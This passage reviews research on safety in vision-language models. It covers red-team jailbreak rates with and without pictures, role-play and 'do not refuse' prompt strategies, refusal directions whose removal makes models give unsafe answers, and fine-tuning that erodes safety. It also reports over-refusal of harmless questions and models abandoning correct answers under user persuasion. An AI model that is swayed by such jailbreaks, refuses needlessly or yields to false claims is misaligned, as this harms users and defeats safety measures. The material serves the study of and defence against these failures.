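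Röttger and colleagues had the resources to test the text-only equivalents on just two models. MiniCPM's unsafe answers fell from 7.3% with pictures (29 answers) to 2.5% with text alone (10 answers), a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Its accidentally safe answers fell from 9.0% to 2.3%. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of prompts in both forms, while its accidentally safe answers fell from 5.5% to 0.5%. With only four unsafe answers in each form, the test could have revealed only a large difference, so it doesn't establish that pictures had no effect on GPT-4o's safety.

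Some of MiniCPM's extra failures may come from poor understanding of the picture rather than a weaker tendency to refuse. The model said no when asked in text whether to hang another person, but yes when shown a photograph of a person and asked whether to "hang them", perhaps because it took the phrase to mean hanging something on a wall. Better safety training might not fix this kind of mistake, because the model has failed to combine the text and the picture.

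Röttger and colleagues also translated the prompts into ten languages and kept the pictures the same. On the 200 prompts that ask for advice, MiniCPM's unsafe answers rose from 3.0% in English to 36.5% in Hindi, mainly because it opened its Hindi answers with "yes" far more often. Changing the language affected this model much more than switching from a text-only prompt to one with a picture. Hindi was an extreme case, since the model's average across the ten languages was 7.5%. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers to these prompts in any language.

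### The same prompts on two generations of commercial models

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used human writers and judges on a larger scale. All three work at Appen, which supplies data for training AI. They had 26 experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, write 363 harmful prompts with pictures and a text-only equivalent of each. Both versions use the same strategy, such as role play or telling the model not to refuse. The topics are illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour.

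They sent these 726 prompts to four commercial models and later to a successor of each. Annotators rated the harm in every answer on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written it or whether the prompt had included a picture. They gave 82,256 ratings in all. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | With picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
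| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 63% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 47% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

These numbers come from a table in the paper's appendix. The main text has different ones for the older models, such as 6.7% with pictures and 4.3% without for GPT-4o. The appendix is more believable because it matches *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), which first published the results for the older models. That paper puts GPT-4o's overall rate at 19%, which is roughly the average of the appendix's 9% and 30% but can't be an average of 6.7% and 4.3%. The main text also describes text prompts as more effective on every older model, but the appendix and the earlier paper both show the opposite for Qwen VL Plus.

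For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, adding a picture barely changed the success rate. Similar rates alone don't show that the weakness is the same in both forms, because different requests could be succeeding in each. A rate of 27% is about 98 of the 363 prompts, and 26% is about 94. These two sets of requests could overlap almost completely or not at all. If success with a picture were unrelated to success with text alone, we would expect about 25 requests to work in both forms.

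GPT-4o was much safer with pictures than without, possibly because it refused more often when a prompt included one. Ford and colleagues estimated from a statistical model that GPT-4o would refuse a typical prompt outright 83% of the time with a picture and 40% of the time without. For GPT-5, both estimates were close to zero. If these figures are right, OpenAI's newer model was no longer so cautious about requests with pictures, and most of the safety gap disappeared with that caution. The estimates should be treated with some care, because they show GPT-4o refusing most often, whereas according to the paper's main text the Claude models did.

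The pairs aren't perfectly matched either. In one pair, the version with a picture asks for the home address of members of a pop group like the person shown, and the text version asks for the address of one singer by name. A model might reasonably treat these differently even if pictures had no effect on it. Also, in 211 of the 363 prompts with pictures, the red teamers combined a harmless picture with harmful text, so a model could recognise most of these requests as harmful from the words alone.

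A follow-up, *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), tested the four newer models on 363 scenarios in US English and Mexican Spanish, with and without pictures. It reports that vulnerability depends on the language, which fits the results of Röttger and colleagues for MiniCPM.

### Newer tests

Later experiments varied the picture more systematically. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models with no picture and with several kinds, including blank, harmless and harmful ones. When the text was openly harmful, five of the models refused more than 90% of the time whatever the picture. Refusal rates in others changed with the picture, but not all in the same direction. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of the harmful requests in plain text and 76.9% with a harmful picture. When it switched to complying, it mentioned the picture first about half the time. Qwen3-VL-2B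 refused 85.6% of the requests without a picture and between 88% and 99% with one, even when the picture was blank.

The same experiment suggests that words trigger refusals more readily than pictures do. When the question was harmless and the picture harmful, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. Models refused more often when the picture contained written text, between 10% and 60% of the time, presumably because they read the text. Many of those refusals would have been unnecessary, since a harmless question about a disturbing picture often deserves an answer.

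The mere presence of an image can also affect how a model responds. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) compared the same prompts with and without an attached image on four hosted models and seven open ones. Attaching an image shifted the point at which many of the models refuse, even though the presence of an attachment carries no information about what the user is asking. The effect was large on some models and absent on others. Language models judged the answers, and the effect was about the same size with each of three judges. *MMJailBench* (2026) likewise found that the effect of the picture's content on jailbreaks depends on the model.

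*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers weaker evidence. In its tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 0.51% of one set of moral dilemmas when they were shown as images and 1.06% when they were shown as text. In a second set, the rates were 0.06% and 0.55%. The paper takes this as a sign that images tend to bypass safety mechanisms. But the model answered about 99% of the dilemmas in every form, and answering a moral dilemma isn't necessarily a failure.

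*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on six recent models, which found that a model can comply with a harmful request when an image conveys the harmful meaning, even if it refuses the same request as text.

The industry's largest jailbreak tests don't settle the matter. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measures how much less safe a model becomes under attack:

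resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers to jailbreaks

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight open models in a test without images. An earlier version included images, but according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, it took the plain prompts for text-only systems from one collection and those for vision-language models from another, MSTS. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the prompts as easily as from the images.

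### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the testers chose their prompts. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts works half the time, with or without a picture. If testers try them all as text, keep the 500 or so that work, and run those again with pictures, about 250 will work. The pictures will seem to have halved the success rate although they had no effect. If testers instead keep the prompts that failed as text, the pictures will seem to have raised the success rate.

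Luo and colleagues kept prompts that had worked on text-only models, so the success rates on their backbones were already high and pictures could raise them only a little. Liu and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-4 answered precisely, which left more of the questions that a text-only model tends to refuse, so pictures could raise the rate on those much further. The prompts from Röttger and colleagues and from Ford and colleagues are better for measuring a picture's effect, because people wrote both versions of each prompt and neither group describes choosing them by how well they worked as text.

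The effect of a picture also depends on whether the text is harmful by itself. If it is, a model can refuse based on the words alone, and the picture often changes little. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* found this in five models, which refused more than 90% of harmful text with every kind of picture. If the danger appears only when the text and picture are combined, the model has to understand the picture before it can refuse, and a weak model may miss the danger or fail to give a useful answer. MiniCPM did both more often with pictures than with text. The first test by Liu and colleagues is an exception, because the text was harmful and a relevant picture still raised the rate sharply. But LLaVA-1.5 is an early model, and its developers had trained it to talk about pictures without teaching it to refuse harmful questions about them.

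The prompts also differ in difficulty. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1% of the simple text-only prompts in MSTS but to 30% of those by Ford and colleagues, whose red teamers were trying to get past its refusals. A test that a model almost never fails can't show whether pictures make it fail more often. In judging MSTS answers, Röttger and colleagues counted only those that encouraged or helped with the act as unsafe, whereas Ford and colleagues counted any harmful content.

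The effect of adding an image also changes when developers update a model. Ford and colleagues used identical prompts throughout and found that a picture lowered the success rate by 21 points on GPT-4o but raised it by one point on GPT-5. On Qwen VL Plus it raised the rate by 16 points, and on that model's successor by two. The gap grew on Pixtral, where text was more effective by two points on the older model and by ten on the newer one.

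## Experiments that change the training or look inside the model

Comparing answers with and without a picture can show that the picture matters, but not which part of the model is responsible. To find that out, researchers change one part and hold the others fixed. For example, training the language backbone on text alone should also reduce harmful answers to prompts with pictures if the weakness lies in the backbone itself, but should leave much of the problem if it lies in how the backbone handles image vectors.

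Training the backbone on text could stop harmful answers about pictures even if the problem began elsewhere, because a backbone that had learned to refuse everything would give no harmful answers at all. Success can therefore show that developers can fix the problem in the backbone, but not that it began there. Researchers also need to check that the model can still do its ordinary work.

### Unlearning harmful answers from text

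Chakraborty and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method they call textual unlearning. They left the image encoder and projection layer of two LLaVA models untouched and trained only small additions to the backbone, known as LoRA adapters. An adapter keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + B · A

The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has about 66,000 numbers to adjust instead of 16.8 million.

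Training lowers a total made of three terms:

total = −0.5 × L_harm + L_refusal + L_ordinary

L_harm is the loss on a harmful answer to a harmful request, and the minus sign makes training raise it, so that the answer becomes less likely. L_refusal is the loss on a short refusal of the same request, as in ordinary safety training. L_ordinary keeps the model's behaviour on harmless questions close to what it was. It compares the original model's probability p₀ for each possible next token with the new probability p:

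L_ordinary = Σ p₀(y) × log(p₀(y) / p(y))

If the original model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%, and the new one gives each 50%, this term is about 0.19. It is zero when the probabilities have not changed.

L_harm has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it by reducing token probabilities. For example, reducing a token's probability from 10% to 0.1% raises its loss from 2.3 to 6.9. Only the other two loss terms counteract this, and in textual unlearning both depend on text alone.

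The table compares textual unlearning with three kinds of training on images and text. It gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as judged by Llama Guard. FigStep is a small set of images containing harmful requests as text.

| Added training | Text requests | Jailbreak in Pieces (images and text) | Subset of JailBreakV (images and text) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
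| Textual unlearning | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Learning to refuse FigStep | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 hours |
| Learning to refuse JailBreakV | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

Textual unlearning sharply reduced harmful answers to prompts with pictures, even though its training data contained no pictures. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 54.9% to 2.1% on one of the two image sets and from 40.7% to 1.6% on the other. The inheritance argument predicts this kind of transfer.

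Chakraborty and colleagues also claim that unlearning with pictures offers no benefit over unlearning with text. Their results don't establish that, because the only pictures they used for unlearning came from FigStep, which contains a single type of attack. They did not try unlearning with the more varied JailBreakV prompts. Teaching the model to refuse those prompts worked nearly as well as textual unlearning, although one of the two image tests came from the same collection. They also make the more modest claim that the range of harms in the training data matters more than whether the data includes pictures, and the table fits that claim well.

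They also reported that the model kept its ordinary abilities. On VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy went from 68.2% to 68.5%. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) applied textual unlearning to the same model and found that its abilities collapsed. On three general tests of how well a model understands pictures, its scores fell to zero on MM-Vet and both parts of MME, and from 33.7 to 17.8 on MMStar. The model had started to repeat itself, especially on MM-Vet and MME.

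Both reports may be accurate. VQA-v2 questions mostly need answers of a word or two, so a fault that appears in longer answers could go undetected, and the two groups may have trained the model slightly differently. The collapse raises a doubt about the safety result, because a judge may score repetitive nonsense as harmless. However, Chakraborty and colleagues measured the variety of words in answers to text questions and found that it rose.

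Text-only training doesn't have to cause such damage. Hu and colleagues also tested a variant called SafeUnlearning, which lowered the MM-Vet score only from 29.8 to 26.7. The unbounded L_harm term may make a model produce nonsense, but they did not test that explanation.

### Tests whose text gives the danger away

Hu and colleagues proposed that text-only training looked so successful because of visual leakage in the tests. Let J be a judge that labels an input safe or unsafe, T the text and I the image. An unsafe pair has visual leakage if

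J(T, I) = J(T)

In one of their examples, the picture shows gambling and the question mentions an online gambling site.

To measure how common this is, they calculated the share of pairs that a judge calls unsafe when it sees both the picture and the text, but not when it sees the text alone. This share was 0.27% for VLSafe, 0.36% for the plain requests in JailBreakV, 0.40% for SafeBench and 0.91% for HarmBench's image section.

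The true gaps are probably larger than these. The judge, a version of Llama Guard that handles images, labeled only 31% of the HarmBench pairs and 55% of the SafeBench pairs unsafe, though both sets are meant to test models with harmful requests. If it tended to miss pairs whose danger lies in the picture, those pairs would count toward neither rate. Hu and colleagues preferred GPT-4o as a judge for prompts without leakage. Still, in nearly all the pairs that the judge did label unsafe, the text alone was enough to reveal the danger.

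They then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 picture-question pairs without leakage. Language models wrote harmful questions about pictures, and GPT-4o reworded each question until the text by itself looked harmless. For example, one question asks only about getting fast results with "this equipment", while the picture shows drugs and syringes. Some pictures came from existing collections, and an image generator made the rest. GPT-4o removed pairs that didn't match or weren't dangerous, and the researchers checked what remained.

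The table shows the share of safe answers from three models after different kinds of training, so higher is better. Llama Guard judged the answers on SafeBench and VLSafe, and GPT-4o judged those on VLSBench.

| Model | Added safety training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| | Text only | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| | Images and text | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
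| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 64.6% | 50.0% | 8.7% |
| | Text only | 97.8% | 99.9% | 14.7% |
| | Images and text | 99.0% | 98.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 87.2% | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| | Text only | 98.8% | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| | Images and text | 100% | 99.2% | 78.4% |

On tests whose text reveals the danger, models trained on text alone scored within three points of models trained with images, and slightly higher on VLSafe. On VLSBench, whose text does not reveal the danger, they scored 7 to 13 points lower. Hu and colleagues conclude that training on text is enough for tests with this leakage and that training with images is preferable for tests without it.

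That conclusion understates the effect of text training on Qwen2-VL-7B, the most capable of the three models. Text training raised the model's safe answers on VLSBench by 54 points, compared with 65 for training with images. Part of what the model learned from text evidently carried over to dangers that the text doesn't name. Some of the gain may be general caution, since the text-trained model's MM-Vet score also fell from 53.8 to 46.5. The text and image training sets also differed in ways other than the pictures, so we can't attribute the remaining gap entirely to pictures.

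Leakage doesn't fully explain the results of Chakraborty and colleagues either. In one of their examples, the user asks how to make the objects in a picture of drug equipment without naming them. After textual unlearning, the model named the objects and refused. But the user is openly asking for instructions there, whereas many VLSBench questions sound like ordinary curiosity. On VLSBench, SafeUnlearning raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers only from 6.6% to 11.7%.

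VLSBench also has a demanding standard, counting an answer as safe only if it refuses or warns the user. GPT-4o gave safe answers to 21.4% of the prompts by that measure. The same model almost never failed on MSTS, which doesn't require a refusal or a warning. A failure on VLSBench may therefore be a missing warning rather than useful help with a crime.

Some of these failures occur even though the model can recognise the danger. When Hu and colleagues added a written instruction to consider safety, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of safe answers on a sample of 500 prompts rose to 44.5%, more than twice the rate that any image-and-text training in the table achieved for that model. If the model had been unable to understand the pictures, the instruction could only have made it more cautious about safe and dangerous prompts alike.

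### Safety lost through further training

Training can also remove safety. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens to a backbone's refusals when developers fine-tune it (train it further) to work with pictures. The researchers gave the same text prompts, without any picture, to a finished vision-language model and to the language model it came from.

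The first two columns of figures show how often each model failed to refuse when given about 500 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with an instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase. The last two use XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. For the harmless questions, a higher figure is better.

| Model | Plain requests | With agreeable opening | Unsafe questions answered | Harmless questions answered |
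|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (backbone) | 3.3% | 69.4% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5% | 78.3% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned data | 5.8% | 73.3% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| Vicuna-13B (backbone) | 0.4% | 49.8% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1% | 74.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned data | 1.7% | 63.5% | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (backbone) | 0% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
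| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

All three vision-language models refused plain-text prompts less often than their backbones did, so the difference must come from the training. This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of prompts with and without pictures. The models also answered more of the harmless questions, so training had weakened refusal in general, much as Lee and colleagues found in the same Llama 2 model.

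Harmful material in the training data caused part of the damage. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data, including sexual content, insults to religions and jailbreak prompts. Without them, the 7B model answered 22.5% of the unsafe questions instead of 26.5%, reversing only 4 points of a 17-point rise. After cleaning, the 13B model answered just two more of the 200 unsafe questions than its backbone did, but the agreeable opening still worked much more often on it than on the backbone.

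Zong and colleagues attribute the rest to forgetting. They did not test whether an equal amount of ordinary text training would have the same effect, and they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a little text was enough to damage safety. Their results therefore show that retraining the backbone can weaken refusal, but not that pictures are the reason.

They also produced a remedy, a training set called VLGuard, which Hu and colleagues later used for the image-and-text training in the table above. It has about 3,000 questions and answers on 2,000 pictures. Some pictures are harmful in themselves, and each harmless one comes with both a safe and an unsafe question. After fine-tuning on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused every FigStep request, whereas before it had failed to refuse 90.4% of them. It still failed to refuse 13.1% of the text requests with an agreeable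 opening. The ordinary examples were needed because the model answered only 41.6% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on VLGuard alone.

One of their comparisons counts against the idea that fixing the backbone with text is enough. When they replaced VLGuard with text-only safety examples, the trained model refused every plain text request but still failed to refuse 87.0% of the FigStep requests. It also failed to refuse 85.1% of the unsafe questions about harmless pictures, compared with 87.5% before training. Much of the danger in those questions should be in the text, so they are where we would most expect text training to work.

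This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores that Hu and colleagues got from text-only training on tests with leakage. One possible reason is that the training texts differed. Another is that Zong and colleagues judged answers by looking for stock refusal phrases, while Hu and colleagues used Llama Guard. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model memorise refusals to particular prompts, whereas unlearning teaches it to avoid harmful answers whatever form the request takes. But Hu and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning, so this can't be the whole explanation.

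In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tested how far the effects of harmful training data spread. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples from a set of face photographs paired with racially stereotyped answers, then tested it on unrelated questions, 150 in text and 250 about everyday photographs. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how harmful or hostile it was, and the worst of three answers to each question counted.

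With an adapter of rank 128, the average score was 70.7 on questions with pictures and 41.2 on text-only questions. With rank 8, it was 39.1 with pictures and 1.2 on text, and the text score was about the same as before the training. Gulati and Raval warn that a safety check without pictures can miss most of the damage, which seems right for the smaller adapter. The gap between the picture and text scores is less informative, because the text questions were not equivalents of the picture questions and every training example had included a picture.

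The training covered layers in both the vision and language parts, so the scores with pictures can't show which part changed. Text questions don't use the image encoder, so the rise in the text score to 41.2 must come from the language layers.

The paper also reports that a training set with only 10% harmful examples produced a score of 39.12. It gives the same score and margin of error for the rank 8 adapter trained on entirely harmful data, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. Training on deliberately harmful answers also differs from the ordinary picture training that Zong and colleagues studied. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject cut the score of 70.7 to 40.8, which repaired much of the damage but far from all of it.

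### Refusal as a direction in the hidden states

Training experiments show that refusals can weaken or return, but not what changes inside the model. To learn that, researchers study the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the vector that represents a token at a given layer, and the last layer's hidden states determine the next token.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in text-only chat models, refusal depends on one direction in the space of these vectors. To find it, the researchers subtracted one average from another:

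r = average hidden state on harmful requests − average hidden state on harmless requests

If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, then r̂ · h measures how far a hidden state h points toward refusal. Removing that part gives

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

If a hidden state has just two numbers, h = (2, 1), and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), then r̂ · h is 2 and h′ is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6), or (0.8, −0.6). The subtraction removes the part of h along r̂ and leaves the part at right angles to r̂ unchanged.

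The chat models at first refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token, the models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding r made them refuse harmless instructions. The prompts and trained weights stayed the same, so the change in the hidden states must have caused the change in behaviour. This is stronger evidence than finding that r̂ · h is higher when a model refuses.

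Later work complicates the idea of a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that many directions can produce refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that year that recognising harm and refusing are separate. Under some jailbreaks, a model's hidden states still marked a request as harmful even though the model no longer refused it.

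*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request was unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest. But pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, with fewer harmful answers and more needless refusals. The paper suggests that all these kinds of refusal share a common core.

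If refusal works in a similar way in vision-language models, a picture could interfere with it by moving the hidden states. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose a similar explanation, in which image vectors shift the backbone's inputs away from the kind of text on which it learned to refuse. For example, if a model refuses whenever r̂ · h exceeds 1 and a harmful question alone gives 1.4, a picture that lowers the value by 0.6 would bring it to 0.8, and the model would comply. A picture that raised the value would make refusal more likely, which would fit the finding that some models refuse more often when a prompt includes a picture.

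Gou and colleagues inferred the shift from the models' answers and did not measure it in the hidden states. To test the idea directly, researchers would have to record how a picture moves the hidden states of a harmful request, cancel that movement and see whether the refusals return. They would also have to check whether an equally large movement in a random direction had the same effect.

Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, studied refusal inside vision-language models, but for harmless questions. (Tanmoy Chakraborty did not take part in the unlearning study.) They asked three models the same questions about the same pictures under two instructions, one ordinary and one telling the model not to answer when uncertain. The cautious instruction made all three decline questions they had answered under the ordinary one. On VQA-v2, the refusal rate for Qwen3-VL-8B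 rose from 0 to 0.32. The paper labels these rates as percentages, but they look like fractions, which would make the second figure 32%.

To check whether the models still used the picture when they declined, Gupta and Chakraborty took the first token of each answer and measured how much its score depended on the picture:

V = score with the original picture − score with a corrupted picture

V did not collapse when the models refused to answer, so the picture still influenced what they wrote. Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the models could see the answer and withheld it. V is weak evidence for that, because the first token a model writes when it refuses is part of the refusal, not the missing answer. Their other finding is stronger evidence, since the models gave answers based on the picture again when the refusal-related part of their hidden states was suppressed.

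Each model's refusal direction was the average hidden state for declined questions minus the average for answered ones. The two groups separated clearly along this direction in Qwen3-VL and moderately in LLaVA-1.6, but largely overlapped in Phi-3-Vision. A method that relies on clear separation along one direction may therefore work on some vision-language models and fail on others.

Gulati and Raval tried a related method to repair their damaged model. They averaged the difference between its hidden states and those of the original model, then subtracted a multiple of that average as the damaged model answered. The best setting lowered the score from 70.7 to 50.4, a smaller reduction than retraining on harmless examples achieved. At another layer, the same multiple left the score at 69.1, possibly because it made the answers less coherent. They also report that ten directions capture 60%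 to 70% of the variation in the damaged model's hidden states. They calculated this from the hidden states as a whole, not from how they differed from the original's, so it doesn't show that the harmful behaviour occupies only ten directions.

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeRI* that safety training which is always active can spoil harmless answers. Their method adds a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state before each new token and estimates the risk that the answer is about to become harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system switches on an adapter trained to steer the answer back to safety, starting with the following token. The adapter switches off after the estimate has stayed below the threshold for a set number of tokens. They report fewer harmful answers with little loss of general ability on several vision-language models, including Qwen3.5-9B.

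### Replacing the picture with a caption

If a picture weakens refusal by changing the backbone's input, replacing the picture with a description in words should help restore refusal. Gou and colleagues built a defence on this idea. The model first answers normally, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it decides so, it writes a caption of the picture with the user's question in mind and answers the question again, using the caption instead of the picture.

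The work began with a test on VLSafe, which pairs 1,110 harmful text requests with harmless pictures that the model doesn't need. Four of five models from 2023 gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the pictures, but nearly 100% without them. The models could still recognise harm. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 answers as safe or unsafe, with or without the picture. This resembles the separation between recognising harm and refusing that Zhao and colleagues found in text-only models, although judging a finished answer may simply be easier than anticipating a harmful one.

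On the eight plainly harmful areas of MM-SafetyBench, the defence raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers from 48% to 90% when the picture contained the written key phrase, and from 49% to 86% when it combined that phrase with a generated picture. The paper reports lower starting averages, 31.7% and 32.1%, but these match neither its separate results for the eight areas nor its stated improvements.

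These gains can't all come from removing the picture. The final prompt also tells the model to answer in a harmless and ethical way. Without that instruction, the model answered plain text questions harmlessly 82% of the time. It did better than that when it had the instruction and captions of written phrases, and Gou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the instruction.

Gou and colleagues also tested the effect of the picture separately. On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmless answers 91.8% of the time with the caption alone and 85.6% with both the caption and the picture, a drop of only about six points. Most of the improvement from roughly 20% remained with the picture present, so it must have come from the caption, the instruction or the second attempt. Gou and colleagues call the absence of the picture the key to safer answers, but that claim is too strong for this test. They report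 a larger drop on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture.

Captions are less reliable when the text doesn't reveal the danger. Hu and colleagues tested them on 200 VLSBench prompts. Safe answers from Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 16.0% with pictures to 22.5% with captions, but those from InternVL2.5-8B fell from 17.0% to 11.5%. With so few prompts, chance could account for either change. A caption can also omit the detail that makes a question dangerous. Even a complete caption only passes the request to the language backbone, so the defence depends on how well the backbone refuses harmful text requests, as Gou and colleagues point out.

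## Experiments on questions that produce biased or false answers

Most of the tests described so far used requests that a model should refuse. But a question that breaks no rule can also steer a model toward a biased or false answer.

A question can steer the answer by assuming something false. Suppose a photo shows a bareheaded chef and the user asks, "What colour is the chef's hat?" The answer to such a question is nearly always a colour, so "white" is a likely next word even though there is no hat. The same thing can happen with a text-only model, for instance if someone asks what year Einstein, who won only one Nobel Prize, won his second.

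A user may also ask about something that can't be determined from the picture, such as the job of a stranger sitting in a park. A good answer would be that the photo doesn't show this. If the model guesses instead, the guess has to come from associations in its training data.

Finally, the user can make a false statement about the picture, for example by insisting that a red bus is blue. The model's answer then depends on whether the statement or the picture influences it more.

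### Wording, prior knowledge and visual error

The same wrong answer can have several causes. A model might call the missing hat white because the question mentioned a hat, because chefs in its training data usually wore white ones, or because it mistook a lamp behind the chef for a hat. Testers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. They can keep the photo and ask neutrally what the chef has on their head. If the error goes away, the wording caused it. If it stays, they can ask the same neutral question about a bareheaded gardener in the same kitchen. If the model answers correctly this time, the error probably came from an association between chefs and hats learned in training. Otherwise, the model is probably misreading the picture.

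Vo, Dang and colleagues applied this kind of control on a larger scale in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025). They criticised earlier tests for putting the false suggestion in the question, for example by asking whether the mouse is smaller than the cat when the picture shows a cat smaller than a mouse. An error could then come from either the question or the model's prior knowledge. They therefore asked neutral questions, such as how many legs an animal has, about altered pictures of familiar things, including a three-legged chicken and changed logos, flags, chess positions and game boards.

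The five commercial models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered set, their average accuracy was 17.05%. To see whether prior knowledge was to blame, Vo and colleagues also measured

bias rate = answers that match the familiar fact / all answers

The average bias rate was 75.70%, but that includes optical illusions and abstract grids, which work differently. For the other five subjects, the published averages imply that about 9% of the answers were correct and roughly 80% gave the familiar number. Most of these errors probably came from prior knowledge, because a model that simply counted badly would have given several different wrong numbers.

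Ordinary visual errors also caused some of the wrong answers. When the researchers removed the backgrounds, which help a model recognise the subject, the bias rate fell by 41 points but accuracy rose by only 21, so about half of the answers that no longer gave the familiar number were still wrong. Some of the pictures were also hard for humans, who scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit.

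Vo and colleagues argue that the visual information reaches the model but is overridden by what the model learned from language. As evidence, they trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it counted legs correctly 95.26% of the time. Outsiders can't inspect the encoders of the five commercial models, so this result must come from other models. Adding a brand's name to a picture of its altered logo also lowered accuracy by two to six points, which fits the idea that part of the problem is knowledge learned from text. A text-only model also learns that chickens have two legs, but this knowledge can conflict with visual evidence only when a model is given a picture.

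### A false statement beside the picture

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested how easily a user can persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. They started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all 11 vision-language models in the study answered correctly. For each question they chose a plausible wrong option, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote messages arguing for it. They call the resulting set ConText-VQA.

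The messages use four kinds of persuasion. If the highest bird in a photo is flying, for example, one message states without argument that it is sitting. Another gives a bogus argument based on visual details, such as the lack of motion blur. A third comes from a supposed expert in image processing, and the last appeals to emotion by describing how calm the bird looks. The researchers tested each kind separately, continuing the conversation for up to four rounds and keeping the model's earlier answers in its context.

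After one round, average accuracy had fallen from 100% to 51.7%. The table shows six of the models and the average for all 11. The last column shows the average result across the four kinds of persuasion after the final round.

| Model | Repetition | Argument | Claimed expertise | Emotion | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% | 66.5% |
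| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% | 56.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6% | 45.4% | 58.7% | 79.1% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| All 11 models | 50.9% | 43.5% | 51.3% | 61.5% | 40.6% |

Every model had just answered the same questions correctly, so these errors can't be ordinary visual mistakes. GPT-4o mini did worse than random guessing among the four options, so the messages made it favor the wrong one.

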